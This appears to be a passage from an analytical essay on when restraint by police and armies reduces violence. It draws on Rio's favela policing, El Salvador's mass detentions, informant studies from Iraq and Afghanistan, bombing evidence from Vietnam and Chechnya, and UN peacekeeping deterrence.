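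Rio moved in the other direction. After a conventional crackdown in 2007, when police killed a record 1,330 people, the state introduced a policy called Pacification. The state announced in advance which favela it would occupy, so traffickers had time to leave or put away their guns. It then stationed permanent police units there and told them to prioritize preventing violence over seizing drugs.

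A force of 2,700 police and soldiers entered the Complexo do Alemão, the main stronghold of the Comando Vermelho, in 2010. Officials expected a fight with at least 500 gunmen, but the operation took a few hours and three people died. A year later the state took Rocinha, Rio's largest favela, without firing a shot. By 2012 violence between the gangs and the state had fallen by 68%. Drug sales continued in the occupied favelas, but residents told researchers that the guns had gone.

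These cases fit Lessing's theory well, but he built the theory with them in mind, so they are not an independent test. Pacification also brought new recruits with training in human rights. Lessing doubts that they explain the change, because traffickers stopped fighting long before the new officers could have won anyone's trust. He has a harder time ruling out the size of the force. A few hundred gunmen facing 2,700 troops might have fled even if they hadn't expected the police to go easier on gangs that didn't shoot.

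An earlier project makes that explanation less likely. From 2001 police kept a preventive presence in a handful of favelas and left dealers alone as long as they did not carry guns openly, sell near schools or employ children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a new commander resumed ordinary raids, and the gangs began confronting the police again.

A gang will hold its fire only if it expects the next commander to honour the bargain. Pacification had the same weakness on a larger scale. By the end of 2014 the state had 37 of the new units, covering about a third of the city's favela residents, and had stretched them too thin. Gangs brought their rifles back, the raids resumed, and in 2019 police in Rio state killed 1,814 people.

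### The Supreme Court's limits on raids

That November the Brazilian Socialist Party asked the Supreme Court to restrain Rio's police, in a case known as ADPF 635. In June 2020 Justice Edson Fachin ruled that during the pandemic police could raid favelas only in exceptional circumstances, which they had to justify in writing to prosecutors. The full court later backed him. The order reduced the force that gangs faced but did not make it conditional on their behaviour. In the invented example, it resembles a return from heavy raids on everyone to light raids on everyone. Lessing's theory would predict fewer gunfights with the police, but it makes no prediction about territory.

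Police largely obeyed at first. They carried out 320 operations in 2020, compared with a yearly average of 808, and killings by police fell by 34% after the order, according to a Federal Fluminense University study described in The Brazilian Report (2021).

The political scientist Jessie Bullock made the most careful study of what followed, and summarised it for general readers on the website Good Authority. She compared daily records from Rio's police precincts before and after police shot dead João Pedro, a 14-year-old, at home shortly before the order. In the first 30 days police killings fell by at least 66%, or 111 deaths. Over three months other homicides fell by 19%, with larger falls in places that police had tended to raid. Robbery, theft and extortion did not change noticeably. Bullock tested whether the pandemic, the season or public anger over the boy's death could explain the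 results, and concluded that they could not. But three months is too short to show whether gangs use a pause in raids to grow stronger.

Evidence from a longer period also suggests that the raids prevented little crime. *Police killings and violent crime* used local data from 2003 to 2019 and found no link between increases in police killings and later falls in crime, and in some cases crime rose afterwards. These correlations can't rule out the possibility that police kill more people in districts where crime is already about to rise.

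Compliance soon weakened. In May 2021 police killed 27 people in a single raid on the Jacarezinho favela. Between June 2020 and January 2025 they reported 4,600 operations in poor neighbourhoods, according to Courthouse News' *Brazil's Supreme Court tackles police tactics as deadly raids continue* (2025). Rio's Public Security Institute recorded about 1,245 police killings in 2020, then 1,356 in 2021 and 1,330 in 2022. Killings fell sharply only after that, to 871 in 2023 and then to 699 in 2024, which was 61% below the 2019 figure. Police were evidently killing fewer people without giving up raids, but the delay makes it harder to credit the court's order alone.

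Critics of the court accept that fewer people died but argue that gangs used the respite to expand. A report that Fachin himself ordered gives them some support. Using police and prosecutors' data, it found that fights over territory had intensified since the restrictions and that the Comando Vermelho was trying to expand its territory (Agência Brasil, 2024). Victor César dos Santos, the state's security secretary, told Courthouse News that barricades had multiplied. His police counted 249 criminal leaders from other states hiding in Rio's favelas. At a hearing of Brazil's Senate (Senado Federal), one speaker called the city a bunker for criminals from elsewhere.

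None of this shows that the court caused the expansion. The share of greater Rio under armed groups' control had been growing for years, from about 8% in 2008 to 20% in 2021, and militias, gangs whose members include corrupt police and soldiers, grew fastest. The report to Fachin described events after the restrictions but did not compare Rio with a similar city that had none. Still, it is plausible that wanted men would move to places where police seldom go.

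Bullock and the critics may both be right, because they measured different things. A gang that takes over a favela and faces no challenger has little reason to shoot anyone, so homicides can fall while its territory grows. Whether restraint succeeds then depends on whether the aim is to save lives or to end the gang's rule.

In April 2025 the full court closed the case with a compromise. It kept requirements such as body cameras and ambulances at raids, but let police judge how much force each operation needed, as long as the force was proportionate. It also ordered the state to make a plan to take back territory from armed groups.

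### The raid of October 2025

Before dawn on 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers went into the Alemão and Penha favela complexes to serve 100 arrest warrants on suspected members of the Comando Vermelho. At least 123 people died, including four officers and two children. A fifth officer died of his wounds weeks later. It was the deadliest police operation documented in Brazil.

Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026), the result of a year of research, found that none of the dead were among the 51 people with warrants in the main investigation behind the raid. Police searched many homes but never entered the house of the gang leader who was their chief target. The 4,400 hours of body-camera footage the researchers reviewed shows none of the killings. Only about 23% of the officers wore cameras, Teletica reports, and some of those covered the lenses or left the cameras in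 vehicles.

Police maintain that all 117 civilians they count among the dead died in gunfights. Human Rights Watch believes that officers executed many of them, and points to autopsies in which 75% of the dead had bullet wounds in the back and 40% in the head. Such a high share of back wounds is hard to explain by running gunfights alone, though these would likely cause some. *Um ano depois, mortes da Operação Contenção ainda são investigadas* (Abdala and Bojunga, 2026) reports that prosecutors had still reached no conclusion about the deaths a year later. By June 2026 they had charged 27 officers with offences committed that day, such as stealing seized rifles and breaking into homes.

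The police took 122 guns from the gang, 96 of them rifles, according to Monteiro de Barros (2026) in *Um ano após megaoperação, Alemão segue sob domínio do Comando Vermelho*. But as that title indicates, the gang still controlled Alemão a year later. *Um ano após Operação Contenção, Penha segue como base de chefe* (Fantti, 2026) reports that a senior trafficker known as Zeus was still based in Penha, where he ran drug sales in another part of Rio and coordinated the gang's business in the state of Rondônia and in Bolivia. The gang might have grown faster without the raid, though nobody can observe whether it would have. Still, there is little sign that the state achieved its stated aims of containing the gang's expansion and breaking up its operations.

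The two operations in Alemão were nearly the same size and 15 years apart. In 2010 the state announced that it was coming, three people died, and police stayed to hold the territory. In 2025 police came by surprise, more than 120 people died, and the gang kept the territory. The announcement can't explain the whole difference, because the gang had changed by 2025 and soldiers took part only in 2010. But a trafficker who expects police to shoot him even if he runs or surrenders has no reason to hold his fire, and if Human Rights Watch is right, traffickers in 2025 had good reason to expect that.

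In a survey of residents across four large groups of favelas, 92% rejected the way police currently carry out raids (Melo, 2026, *Prestes a completar um ano, megaoperação na Penha e Alemão ainda divide*). Rio's governor-elect, Douglas Ruas, has proposed permanent occupation of gang territory. This would restore one half of Pacification, the lasting police presence. The other half, easing pressure on gangs that put their guns away, would take a separate decision.

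### El Salvador's mass detention

El Salvador's government broke the gangs that had controlled neighbourhoods across the country, which Rio's government had failed to do with its own gangs. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days. President Nayib Bukele's allies in congress responded with a state of exception, which let police arrest people without a warrant. By its fourth anniversary, congress had renewed it 48 times and the authorities had detained more than 91,300 people, according to The Tico Times' *500 prisoners die in El Salvador custody during Bukele anti gang crackdown* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the population.

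Official figures show 1,147 homicides in 2021, the last full year before the crackdown, and 114 in 2024. The exact numbers are doubtful because the government leaves out people whom police and soldiers kill in reported confrontations, and critics argue that it also omits some killings in prisons and bodies from hidden graves. But even if the true figure for 2024 were twice the official one, it would still be 80% below the 2021 figure. Some of Bukele's strongest critics accept that the gangs have collapsed. El Faro, a newspaper that has investigated his government for years, writes in *Blanca Osmilda, Arrested at 60 in Gang-Free Community* that the policy dismantled them.

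However, homicides in El Salvador had already fallen by 83% from their 2015 level of about 6,650 before the state of exception began. Secret dealings probably explain part of that decline. According to El Faro, Bukele's government had a pact with the gangs, and the crackdown followed its collapse. Killings had also dropped sharply after an earlier government arranged a truce in 2012, then climbed to the 2015 record after the truce broke down.

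Such deals reward gangs for holding back, as a conditional crackdown does, but they let the gang decide what it gets in return. A gang that wants better prison conditions can kill people until the government offers them. Lessing calls this violent lobbying, and many observers interpreted the March 2022 killings that way. If they were right, the gangs badly misjudged the government's response.

Many of the people arrested in the crackdown had nothing to do with gangs. Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people, roughly a tenth of those arrested by then. The full number is unknown. When journalists asked for total arrests and releases, two state bodies replied that the information did not exist or that their systems did not produce it, according to El Salvador Now's *State has no record of arrests and releases* (2026). Courts try defendants in groups,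 which makes an individual defence impossible, according to WOLA's *Four years of ongoing human rights violations in El Salvador* (2026). Since August 2025 the state has been able to hold people accused of belonging to criminal organisations for up to five years before trial, according to *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026).

Muth's *Inside El Salvador's prisons* cites a count by the rights group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, which had documented 537 deaths in custody by 17 June 2026. That is about 127 a year, more than the country's official homicide count for 2024, although lack of medical care caused some of these deaths. The group says that 94% of the dead were not gang members. It relies on testimony, medical records and other unofficial sources, and the government keeps its own data on prison deaths secret. Even if the 94% figure is right, it does not give the share of innocent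 people among all detainees, because elderly and sick prisoners may be more likely to die and less likely to belong to a gang.

### Was it force or detention?

The arrests in El Salvador, which supporters of harsh policing often cite as proof that force works, involved little fighting. Salvadoran gangs lived mainly on extortion and had far fewer military weapons than the Comando Vermelho. Many members had gang tattoos and were already in police files. When soldiers surrounded their neighbourhoods, most had no realistic way to resist. This fits Lessing's prediction that gangs will hide from overwhelming force even when they get no reward for hiding.

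Hiding did not protect gang members, because police could now arrest someone on as little as an anonymous call or an old tattoo. The government made their capture almost certain by accepting that it would also imprison many innocent people. A rule of minimum force would have permitted most of these arrests, since few suspects resisted. Due process safeguards, such as a judge who asks for proof, were the obstacle.

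El Salvador's history suggests that detention was decisive. In 2003 the government began a policy called Mano Dura ("iron fist"), under which police rounded up thousands of young men who looked like gang members. Judges released most of them for lack of evidence, and homicides rose. The arrests of 2022 began similarly, but the government kept the prisoners in prison. The gangs could not recruit fast enough to replace tens of thousands of men at once.

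The effect of violence inside the prisons is harder to assess. Survivors describe guards beating new arrivals, in one case so badly that a young man later died. Beating people who are already locked up does not incapacitate them further. It may frighten those still free, but no study has separated the effect of that fear from the effect of detention. No one knows whether slower, lawful prosecutions of the gangs' core members would have achieved most of the same result.

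Other governments have copied the emergency powers with much less success. Honduras declared its own state of exception in December 2022. Homicides fell, though far less than in El Salvador, and gangs kept extorting bus drivers and shopkeepers. Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, declared an internal armed conflict against 22 criminal groups in January 2024 and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Killings dropped that year, but Ecuador had 4,619 homicides in the first half of 2025, 47% more than in the same months of 2024.

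One reason may be that the opponents were different. Blattman (2025), an economist who reviewed the evidence on policies against organised crime, argues that a crackdown's effect depends heavily on how criminals earn their money and how tightly they are organised. Ecuador's gangs help to move cocaine to ports, so they can buy better weapons than an extortion gang can. They are also split into many rival groups, and when soldiers weaken one, another may fight to take its routes. Lessing's model is consistent with this, because in it gangs fight at any given level of repression once profits are large enough.

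Scale is another obstacle. Ecuador has 18 million people and would need room for about 270,000 prisoners to detain the same share of its population as El Salvador has. When Noboa declared war on the gangs, Ecuador's prisons held just over a tenth of that number, and gangs controlled several of the prisons.

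## How civilians respond to restraint: information and recruitment in insurgencies

El Salvador's police could recognise many gang members by their tattoos, but insurgents usually take more care to look like everyone else. A part-time guerrilla may farm by day and bury a bomb at night. Soldiers who pass him on the road can't tell him from his neighbours, though the neighbours often know who he is. An army in this position usually has more firepower than it can use, but it can identify far fewer insurgents than it needs to.

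Civilians can affect an insurgency by telling the army what they know or by joining the rebels. Informing takes a phone call, so people's willingness to do it can change within a week. Joining takes longer to have any effect, since the rebels must absorb a recruit before he is useful.

Both decisions bear on the earlier calculation of when violence is worthwhile for an attacker. A tip raises *p*, the chance of a penalty, and lowers *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. If minimum force keeps civilians willing to talk, the higher *p* may make up for the cap on *c*, the severity of the penalty. Recruitment changes the number of opponents, which the calculation does not include.

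### A model with three players

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter published an influential model of informing in 2011. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, describe it as a game between rebels, a government and civilians. The rebels choose how much violence to use against the government, and some of it hurts civilians. At the same time, the government chooses how much force to use, which also hurts civilians. It also chooses how much to spend on local services that civilians will enjoy if it gains control. Civilians then decide whether to inform on the rebels.

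A stripped-down version shows the logic. Let *B* be what a civilian gains if the government wins, *V* the harm the rebels do to her, *H* the harm the government's forces do to her, and *T* the expected cost of rebel retaliation if she informs. She informs when

*B* + *V* − *H* > *T*.

Rebels want to use as much violence as they can without setting off a wave of tips, so they go up to the point where

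*V* = *T* + *H* − *B*.

As an invented example, suppose *T* is 10, *B* is 4 and *H* is 3. The rebels can then do up to 9 units of harm before people start to inform on them. If careless air strikes raise *H* to 6, that limit rises to 12. If the army instead stays careful, so that *H* remains 3, and the government opens a clinic that raises *B* to 7, the limit falls to 6.

The main result is that civilians are less likely to inform when the government harms them and more likely to inform when the rebels do. Restraint by the army reduces the violence rebels can commit before civilians inform on them, even though it doesn't frighten the rebels. Rebels also can't control exactly whom a bomb kills, so an attack that goes wrong can exceed that limit and lead to tips they did not expect.

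*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2010) argues that one or two civilian informants could make a large difference locally in Iraq. The US-led Coalition generally raided a house once it had two independent sources, and a successful raid could weaken the insurgents in an area for weeks or months. This gave civilians a reason to inform, even though one tip seldom decides a war. They may also have informed out of revenge, or to protect themselves from whichever side seemed more dangerous.

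However, harm by the army should lose it more tips than the same harm by insurgents would bring in, because withholding a tip is safer than giving one. Someone angry with the army can punish it by staying silent, at no risk to himself, but someone angry with the insurgents has to phone in a tip, and insurgents who found the number in his call records would probably torture and kill him.

### Attacks and tips in Iraq

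Soldiers kill more civilians where there is more fighting, so a simple count would link civilian deaths to insurgent attacks even if neither caused the other. Condra and Shapiro addressed this by using the element of chance in civilian deaths, since whether a stray bullet kills anyone depends on who happens to be in its path. In Iraqi districts, the number of insurgent attacks had a correlation of 0.95 from one week to the next, while the number of civilians whom Coalition forces killed had a correlation of only 0.04. After controlling for the general level of fighting, they could treat much of the remaining variation in civilian deaths as random.

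One study tracked all 104 Iraqi districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. Its data on 168,730 attacks came from Coalition records, and its data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, which compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians while attacking troops. Both effects disappeared within four weeks.

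Estimates of how much civilian casualties affect later attacks differ. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, report that a typical Coalition incident in Sunni areas killed two civilians and led to about 0.6 extra attacks over the next week in an average Sunni district. An average insurgent incident killed 3.7 people and led to about 0.4 fewer attacks in an average district. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, give a larger estimate for Coalition incidents of about two extra attacks over two weeks.

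The effects were strongest in cities and in districts where no sect or ethnic group dominated, which is where informing should matter most. City streets have more witnesses, and insurgents have a harder time identifying who talked. In mixed districts, no single militia could easily silence everyone. But attacks are only indirect evidence about informing. Angry residents might have pressed the insurgents to avenge a death, in which case attacks would have risen even if nobody had stopped sending tips.

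Shaver and Shapiro measured the tips themselves, using weekly counts for 13 provinces from June 2007 to June 2008 that they read off graphs in declassified military briefings. Tips came by telephone, by email and in person. Three out of four calls to the national hotline were harassment or death threats, so the military's graphs included only tips that staff had judged useful. The median province received 24 of these a week.

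An Iraqi province produced about 0.8 fewer tips in the following week for each civilian Coalition forces killed, and about 0.5 more for each civilian insurgents killed. Felter and Shapiro estimate the loss after a median Coalition incident at about 1.6 tips, or 7% of a median week's total. Even one tip could matter a great deal, since tips led soldiers to bomb-making factories and to a cache of more than 450 anti-tank mines.

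The gap between 0.8 and 0.5 would be expected if silence is safer than informing, but it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16 in the main model). Provinces are also too large to show whether the people who stopped calling lived near the dead. However, the drop in tips remained under many changes to the statistical model, and a check found, as expected, that deaths in a later week did not predict tips in an earlier one.

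In the data, tips fall for about a week after the Coalition kills civilians, and attacks rise over a similar period of one to two weeks. Both changes could happen without insurgents gaining any recruits.

Armies can also try to repair the damage after killing civilians. American commanders in Iraq sometimes made condolence payments to the victims' families, and Daniel Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) found that insurgent violence fell where they did so. Commanders chose when to pay, and may have paid more readily where they already had good relations with local leaders, so the payments may explain only part of the drop. Still, the finding fits the model, in which compensation offsets some of *H*.

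### Retaliation in Afghanistan

Condra and colleagues asked whether the same thing happened in Afghanistan, where the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) kept its own records of the civilian harm each side caused. Between January 2009 and March 2010, ISAF counted 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents caused more than 86% of these casualties. The researchers tried to distinguish four ways civilian casualties might change the number of attacks, each with its own timing and reach.

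| Mechanism | What happens after ISAF harms civilians | Effect on attacks | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Civilians send fewer tips | Rise within weeks | Near the incident |
| Capacity | Insurgents have also lost men or weapons, because troops take more risks with civilians when the target is valuable | Fall for about two weeks | Near the incident |
| Revenge | Relatives and neighbours join the insurgents | Rise over months | Near the incident |
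| Propaganda | People elsewhere hear of it and join | Rise over months | Across the country |

The Afghan pattern looked like revenge. Among districts with similar recent violence and ethnic make-up in the same quarter of the year, attacks rose gradually where ISAF had harmed more civilians, and the effect peaked 14 weeks later. Casualties in neighbouring districts made no difference, which counts against propaganda as the explanation. Nearly all of the increase came from areas where most people are Pashtun, an ethnic group whose social code attaches great importance to personal revenge. Civilian casualties that insurgents caused had no reliable effect on later attacks.

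The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In their abstract and conclusion, Condra and colleagues estimate that an average ISAF incident, with two casualties, led to one more attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In their introduction, they estimate six more attacks. They also had no count of recruits, so they inferred recruitment from the timing and location of attacks.

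Findings like these supported General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 order to limit air strikes and artillery in Afghanistan. Felter and Shapiro illustrate the argument with a US Marine battalion in Garmsir, a district in the south. In January 2010 a crowd that believed Americans had defaced a Koran threw bricks and rocks at the Marines, several of whom suffered concussion. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to respond with more force, but they did not. The Taliban had invented the rumour. In the following months the battalion was among the best in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because of tips from residents. It may have been on good terms with them before the riot, so the case does not prove that restraint led to the tips.

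Studies in this field share many authors. Shapiro co-wrote the 2011 model and nearly all the studies that test it in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Felter, a retired Special Forces colonel, led an advisory team at ISAF. Their data come mostly from military records and their methods are open to inspection, but few outsiders have tested the same claims with equally good data.

### Why Iraq and Afghanistan differed

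Condra and colleagues ran the Afghan analysis on Iraqi data and found no long-run rise in attacks. This is consistent with the earlier Iraqi result, which concerned week-to-week changes, because attacks can rise briefly after a killing without changing the trend over several months.

Their explanation is that the two insurgencies were short of different things. Condra and Shapiro found little sign that Iraqi groups lacked fighters, but plenty of evidence that they worried about informers. In Afghanistan, extra men may have mattered more. The number of troops also differed, since the Coalition had far more soldiers in Iraq, relative to the population, than ISAF had in Afghanistan. A simplified version of the researchers' formula shows why this matters:

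attacks = *N* × (1 − *f* × *i*).

Here *N* is the number of attacks the insurgents could mount if nobody interfered, which grows with recruits and equipment. *f* is the army's strength relative to the population, and *i* is the share of useful information that civilians pass on. Both run from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies them because an arrest requires both a tip about where to go and soldiers to act on it. The table uses invented numbers, starting with *N* at 100 and *i* at 0.5.

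| Situation | Attacks with few troops (*f* = 0.2) | Attacks with many troops (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 60 |
| Recruits raise *N* to 110 | 99 (+9) | 66 (+6) |
| Civilians hold back tips and *i* falls to 0.4 | 92 (+2) | 68 (+8) |

New insurgent recruits add more attacks than the loss of tips from civilians does when there are few troops, but the loss of tips adds more when there are many. Afghanistan resembles the first case and Iraq the second.

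This is a reasonable account of two cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the difference, and the wars differed in many other ways. Fighting in Iraq was more urban. The Iraqi casualty figures came from the press and the Afghan ones from ISAF. The matching also worked poorly for Iraq, where districts in which the Coalition killed civilians were on a different path before the killings. If anything, attacks there fell in the long run. So Iraqis may have retaliated in ways the data can't show.

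Newer evidence suggests that information mattered in Afghanistan too. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) uses military records from 2006 to 2014 to study 398 Afghan districts week by week. When insurgents hurt civilians while attacking troops, tips to the security forces rose the following week by roughly one for every five or six such incidents. The reaction depended on whether people could tell whom to blame. Mortar and rocket fire, which comes from out of sight, produced no measurable change in tips.

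Wright and colleagues then examined how tips related to military results. In an average district, an increase of 0.6 tips about bombs in one week was associated with 11% more roadside bombs found and cleared the next week. More tips overall were also associated with more insurgents captured. The Iraqi studies had not established the link between tips and military results.

The US military did not release detailed records of the harm its own side caused, so Wright and colleagues used surveys to study how civilians responded to it. Among 86,524 Afghans interviewed in 2013 and 2014, those who thought government forces did too little to avoid hurting civilians were 9 to 10 percentage points less likely to say they would very likely report a bomb. Those who thought insurgents did too little were 11 to 12 points more likely to say so. People who already dislike the government may both judge its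 soldiers harshly and refuse to help them, so the surveys can't establish cause and effect. But they do measure whether civilians notice an army's efforts to spare them, which casualty counts don't.

These tips are compatible with the slow rise in attacks that Condra and colleagues found. In a country with few troops, losing a handful of tips would barely change the number of attacks, and the effect of recruits would be easier to see.

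### Bombing by rounding in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American planners used a computer to rate the security of hamlets in South Vietnam, and a quirk in how it calculated the ratings produced some of the best evidence on heavy force. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) worked out how the ratings affected bombing. The Viet Cong were communist insurgents, and their local members were often part-time fighters in their own villages. Air attacks on them were imprecise. Half the bombs from the F-105, a common type of aircraft, fell more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to hit the wrong houses.

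American advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, on topics like enemy activity, taxes and schools. The computer turned most of the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into one overall grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners saw the grade but not the scores behind it. They considered it among other things when choosing where to bomb, and a worse grade made bombing more likely.

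In a simplified case with two scores, the computer rounds each to the nearest whole number, averages them and rounds the average down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.50 gets two fives and an overall 5, or A. If the second score were 4.49, it would round to four, and the hamlet would get an overall 4, or B. The two hamlets are practically the same, but planners are more likely to bomb the one rated B.

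The unrounded scores had never left the computer's memory, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from data tapes, which survived because of a lawsuit against IBM, and from uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington. This let them compare about 12,000 hamlets that had scored just above or just below a threshold. The two groups had looked alike beforehand. In the next quarter, the share of months with bombing or shelling nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold, against an average of 28%. The threshold made no difference during a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners. It also did not affect where ground troops went.

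Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing over the rest of the American war raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; the overall average was 38%. The squads consisted of villagers, so the increase came at least partly from local recruitment. The chance of an active Viet Cong political branch rose by 25 points, and the chance in a given month of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points. Village authorities also became 25 points less likely to collect taxes regularly.

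American strategists had expected bombing to drive peasants into cities, away from the guerrillas, or at least to deter nearby villages from supporting them. Dell and Querubin found no significant effect on population and little effect on neighbouring places. They also found that bombing made a hamlet less secure, which worsened its security grade and led to more bombing.

The researchers got the 27-point figure by measuring the effect of the small change in bombing that rounding caused, then scaling it up to the average amount of bombing. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 5 to 49 points. The estimate also applies only to hamlets where a small difference in the grade changed the bombing decision. If planners knew that a Viet Cong commander was in a village, they would have bombed it whatever its grade. The study therefore provides evidence about bombing based on limited intelligence,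 but little about well-aimed strikes.

American forces in Vietnam used leaflets to threaten villages with destruction if they let the Viet Cong operate from them. The threat had the form of a conditional crackdown, but it was harder to comply with than the one in Rio, because a trafficker could put his own gun away, while unarmed farmers had to throw out men with rifles.

### The boundary between the Marines and the Army

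Dell and Querubin also compared two styles of ground war. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the region just south of it. A Marine manual from 1940 set the goal in small wars as "decisive results with the least application of force". In Vietnam the Marines placed small units in villages alongside local militias, built schools and ran clinics. The Army sent large units to find enemy forces and relied on artillery and air power to destroy them.

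The comparison covers 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Before the Marines arrived in 1965, the Viet Cong had attacked the two sides about equally often. Afterwards, hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, were less likely to have armed Viet Cong present, and had better schooling and health care. But the Viet Cong's political branch was just as active on both sides. The difference in deaths among American and South Vietnamese troops was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

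Opinion surveys might show whether the Marines had won people over or had merely looked weak. People in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans, and they had more confidence in South Vietnamese forces. But interviewers had visited only 13 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the region's boundary, so Dell and Querubin had to widen the comparison to 100 kilometres. Over that distance the two sides differ in more ways, and the boundary no longer works as a natural experiment. Some people may also have told interviewers what they thought they wanted to hear.

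The larger difficulty is that the Marines did several things at once. They used less firepower, lived among villagers, trained militias and provided services, and comparing areas across the boundary can't separate the effects of these measures. Marine officers could also spend a full year in combat posts, compared with six months for Army officers, and may have learned more. Recruits to the two services had similar test scores, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results. The results favour the Marines' approach as a whole, and an army that used less firepower without the other measures might not have done as well.

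### The shelling of Chechen villages

Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Russia's war in Chechnya is the best-known result on the other side. Dell and Querubin report that he compared changes in insurgent attacks across villages and found that attacks fell substantially in those shelled by Russian artillery. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random, because gunners fired at random intervals and were often drunk. If so, his comparison is about as free of selection bias as the one in Vietnam, and the army's choice of targets doesn't explain why he found the opposite result.

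The result is hard to explain as villagers learning to keep the rebels out, because random shelling hits cooperative villages as often as hostile ones and so does not teach that lesson. Theorists of civil war make this point when they recommend selective violence, aimed at identified opponents, over indiscriminate violence. Chechen villagers may have believed that obedience would protect them, or may simply have been terrified, but an explanation based on terror must also account for why far heavier bombing did not terrify the Vietnamese in the same way.

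Differences in what the two studies measured don't explain their differing results either, because Dell and Querubin counted both attacks and guerrilla squads, and both rose. Resentment of outsiders doesn't explain them, because many Chechens regarded the Russians as foreign occupiers, much as many Vietnamese regarded the Americans.

The number of troops is a more promising explanation, but it can't account for the fall in attacks that Lyall found. Russia had a large army in a small republic, and in the formula above a high *f* reduces the effect of new recruits. More recruits still mean more attacks, however. Similarly, if hardly any Chechens were willing to inform for the Russians to begin with, Russia would have lost few tips by shelling, which would explain only why attacks didn't rise.

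Shelling must have made it harder for rebels to operate near those villages, since attacks fell. It may have killed fighters, destroyed their stores or driven away the families who fed them. In Vietnam, though, most villagers stayed, partly because they could not make a living elsewhere. Villagers in Chechnya may also have begged the rebels to fight somewhere else, and rebels who depended on them may have agreed. If the rebels only moved their attacks elsewhere, Russia gained little overall.

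Duration could matter too. The average Vietnamese hamlet in the study had bombs or shells land nearby in about one month out of four, for years, which gave aggrieved residents time to form guerrilla squads. A few shells might disrupt a rebel group before anyone had time to join it. These explanations are guesses that fit the known facts. Those facts are enough to rule out the claim that indiscriminate force always backfires, and weak evidence of a long-run fall in attacks in Iraq also counts against it.

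### When civilians can make a difference

Restraint brings in useful information only when the opponent is hidden and somebody else knows where he is. Felter and Shapiro discuss a First World War case in which British soldiers clearing a French town had to decide whether to shout a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar. A shout might save a French family, but it would give any Germans inside a chance to shoot first. Although the moral case for shouting is strong, the military benefit was close to nil, because the British did not need the family's help to find the German army.

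That person must also be able to act on what she knows. Anonymous phone lines made informing safer in Iraq, and insurgents responded by flooding the lines with calls and vandalising the billboards that advertised them. In Afghanistan the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their masts at night. In the model, both sides were trying to change *T*, which represents how difficult and dangerous it is to inform. If rebels control a village so tightly that any informer is killed, people there may say nothing, however much they know and however well the army behaves. Many residents of Rio's gang-run favelas are in a similar position.

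Recruitment also depends on whether a bereaved farmer can reach a rebel group that wants him. The Afghan effect stopped at the district border, which suggests that distance matters. A group that already has more volunteers than it can arm will gain little from another.

Finally, informers have to prefer the government to the rebels, or at least not mind helping it. Felter and Shapiro concede that even the most careful army will struggle to win support for a government that people see as corrupt or illegitimate. In the model, such a government has a *B* below zero. The army can respond by reducing *H*, but only to zero. If *T* is 10 and *B* is −5, the rebels can still do 15 units of harm before anyone informs on them, even if the army never hurts a civilian.

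## Peacekeeping: deterrence by presence, and its failure when the threat is not believed

Unlike most armies that fight insurgents, UN peacekeepers usually have less firepower than they would need in a serious battle. A remote base might hold 150 soldiers with rifles, machine guns and a few armoured vehicles, in a district where a thousand rebels operate. The rebels could probably overrun the base if they decided to.

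Armed groups usually leave a peacekeeping base alone, because attacking it risks more than a fight with the soldiers inside. Peacekeepers see who did what and report it. A rebel commander who kills them, or who massacres villagers in front of them, may face sanctions, an arrest warrant or an angry foreign sponsor, and stronger troops may come after him. The base can therefore deter attacks that its own soldiers couldn't stop.

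Under the United Nations guidelines, force is meant to deter opponents and not necessarily to defeat them. The guidelines advise commanders to put enough troops at the scene of likely violence to show that the mission could respond. But the UN keeps its rules of engagement confidential, so an armed group has to judge what the troops may do by what they did last time.

In the earlier notation, a penalty deters when *p* × *c* > *g*. For a lightly armed patrol, most of the penalty *c* comes after the attack, and *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that it comes. For that to happen, the soldiers on the spot must resist, their home government must let them, a reserve must arrive in time, and the host government must let the reserve through. If these four steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. The table uses invented numbers.

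| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all four succeed | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 6% | 16 |

A mission in which each step works four times out of five would carry out its threat less than half the time. The steps are not independent, because a government that doubts the reserve will come is more likely to order its soldiers to stay in their base. An attacker who knows about one weak step may therefore expect others.

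### Do more peacekeepers mean fewer deaths?

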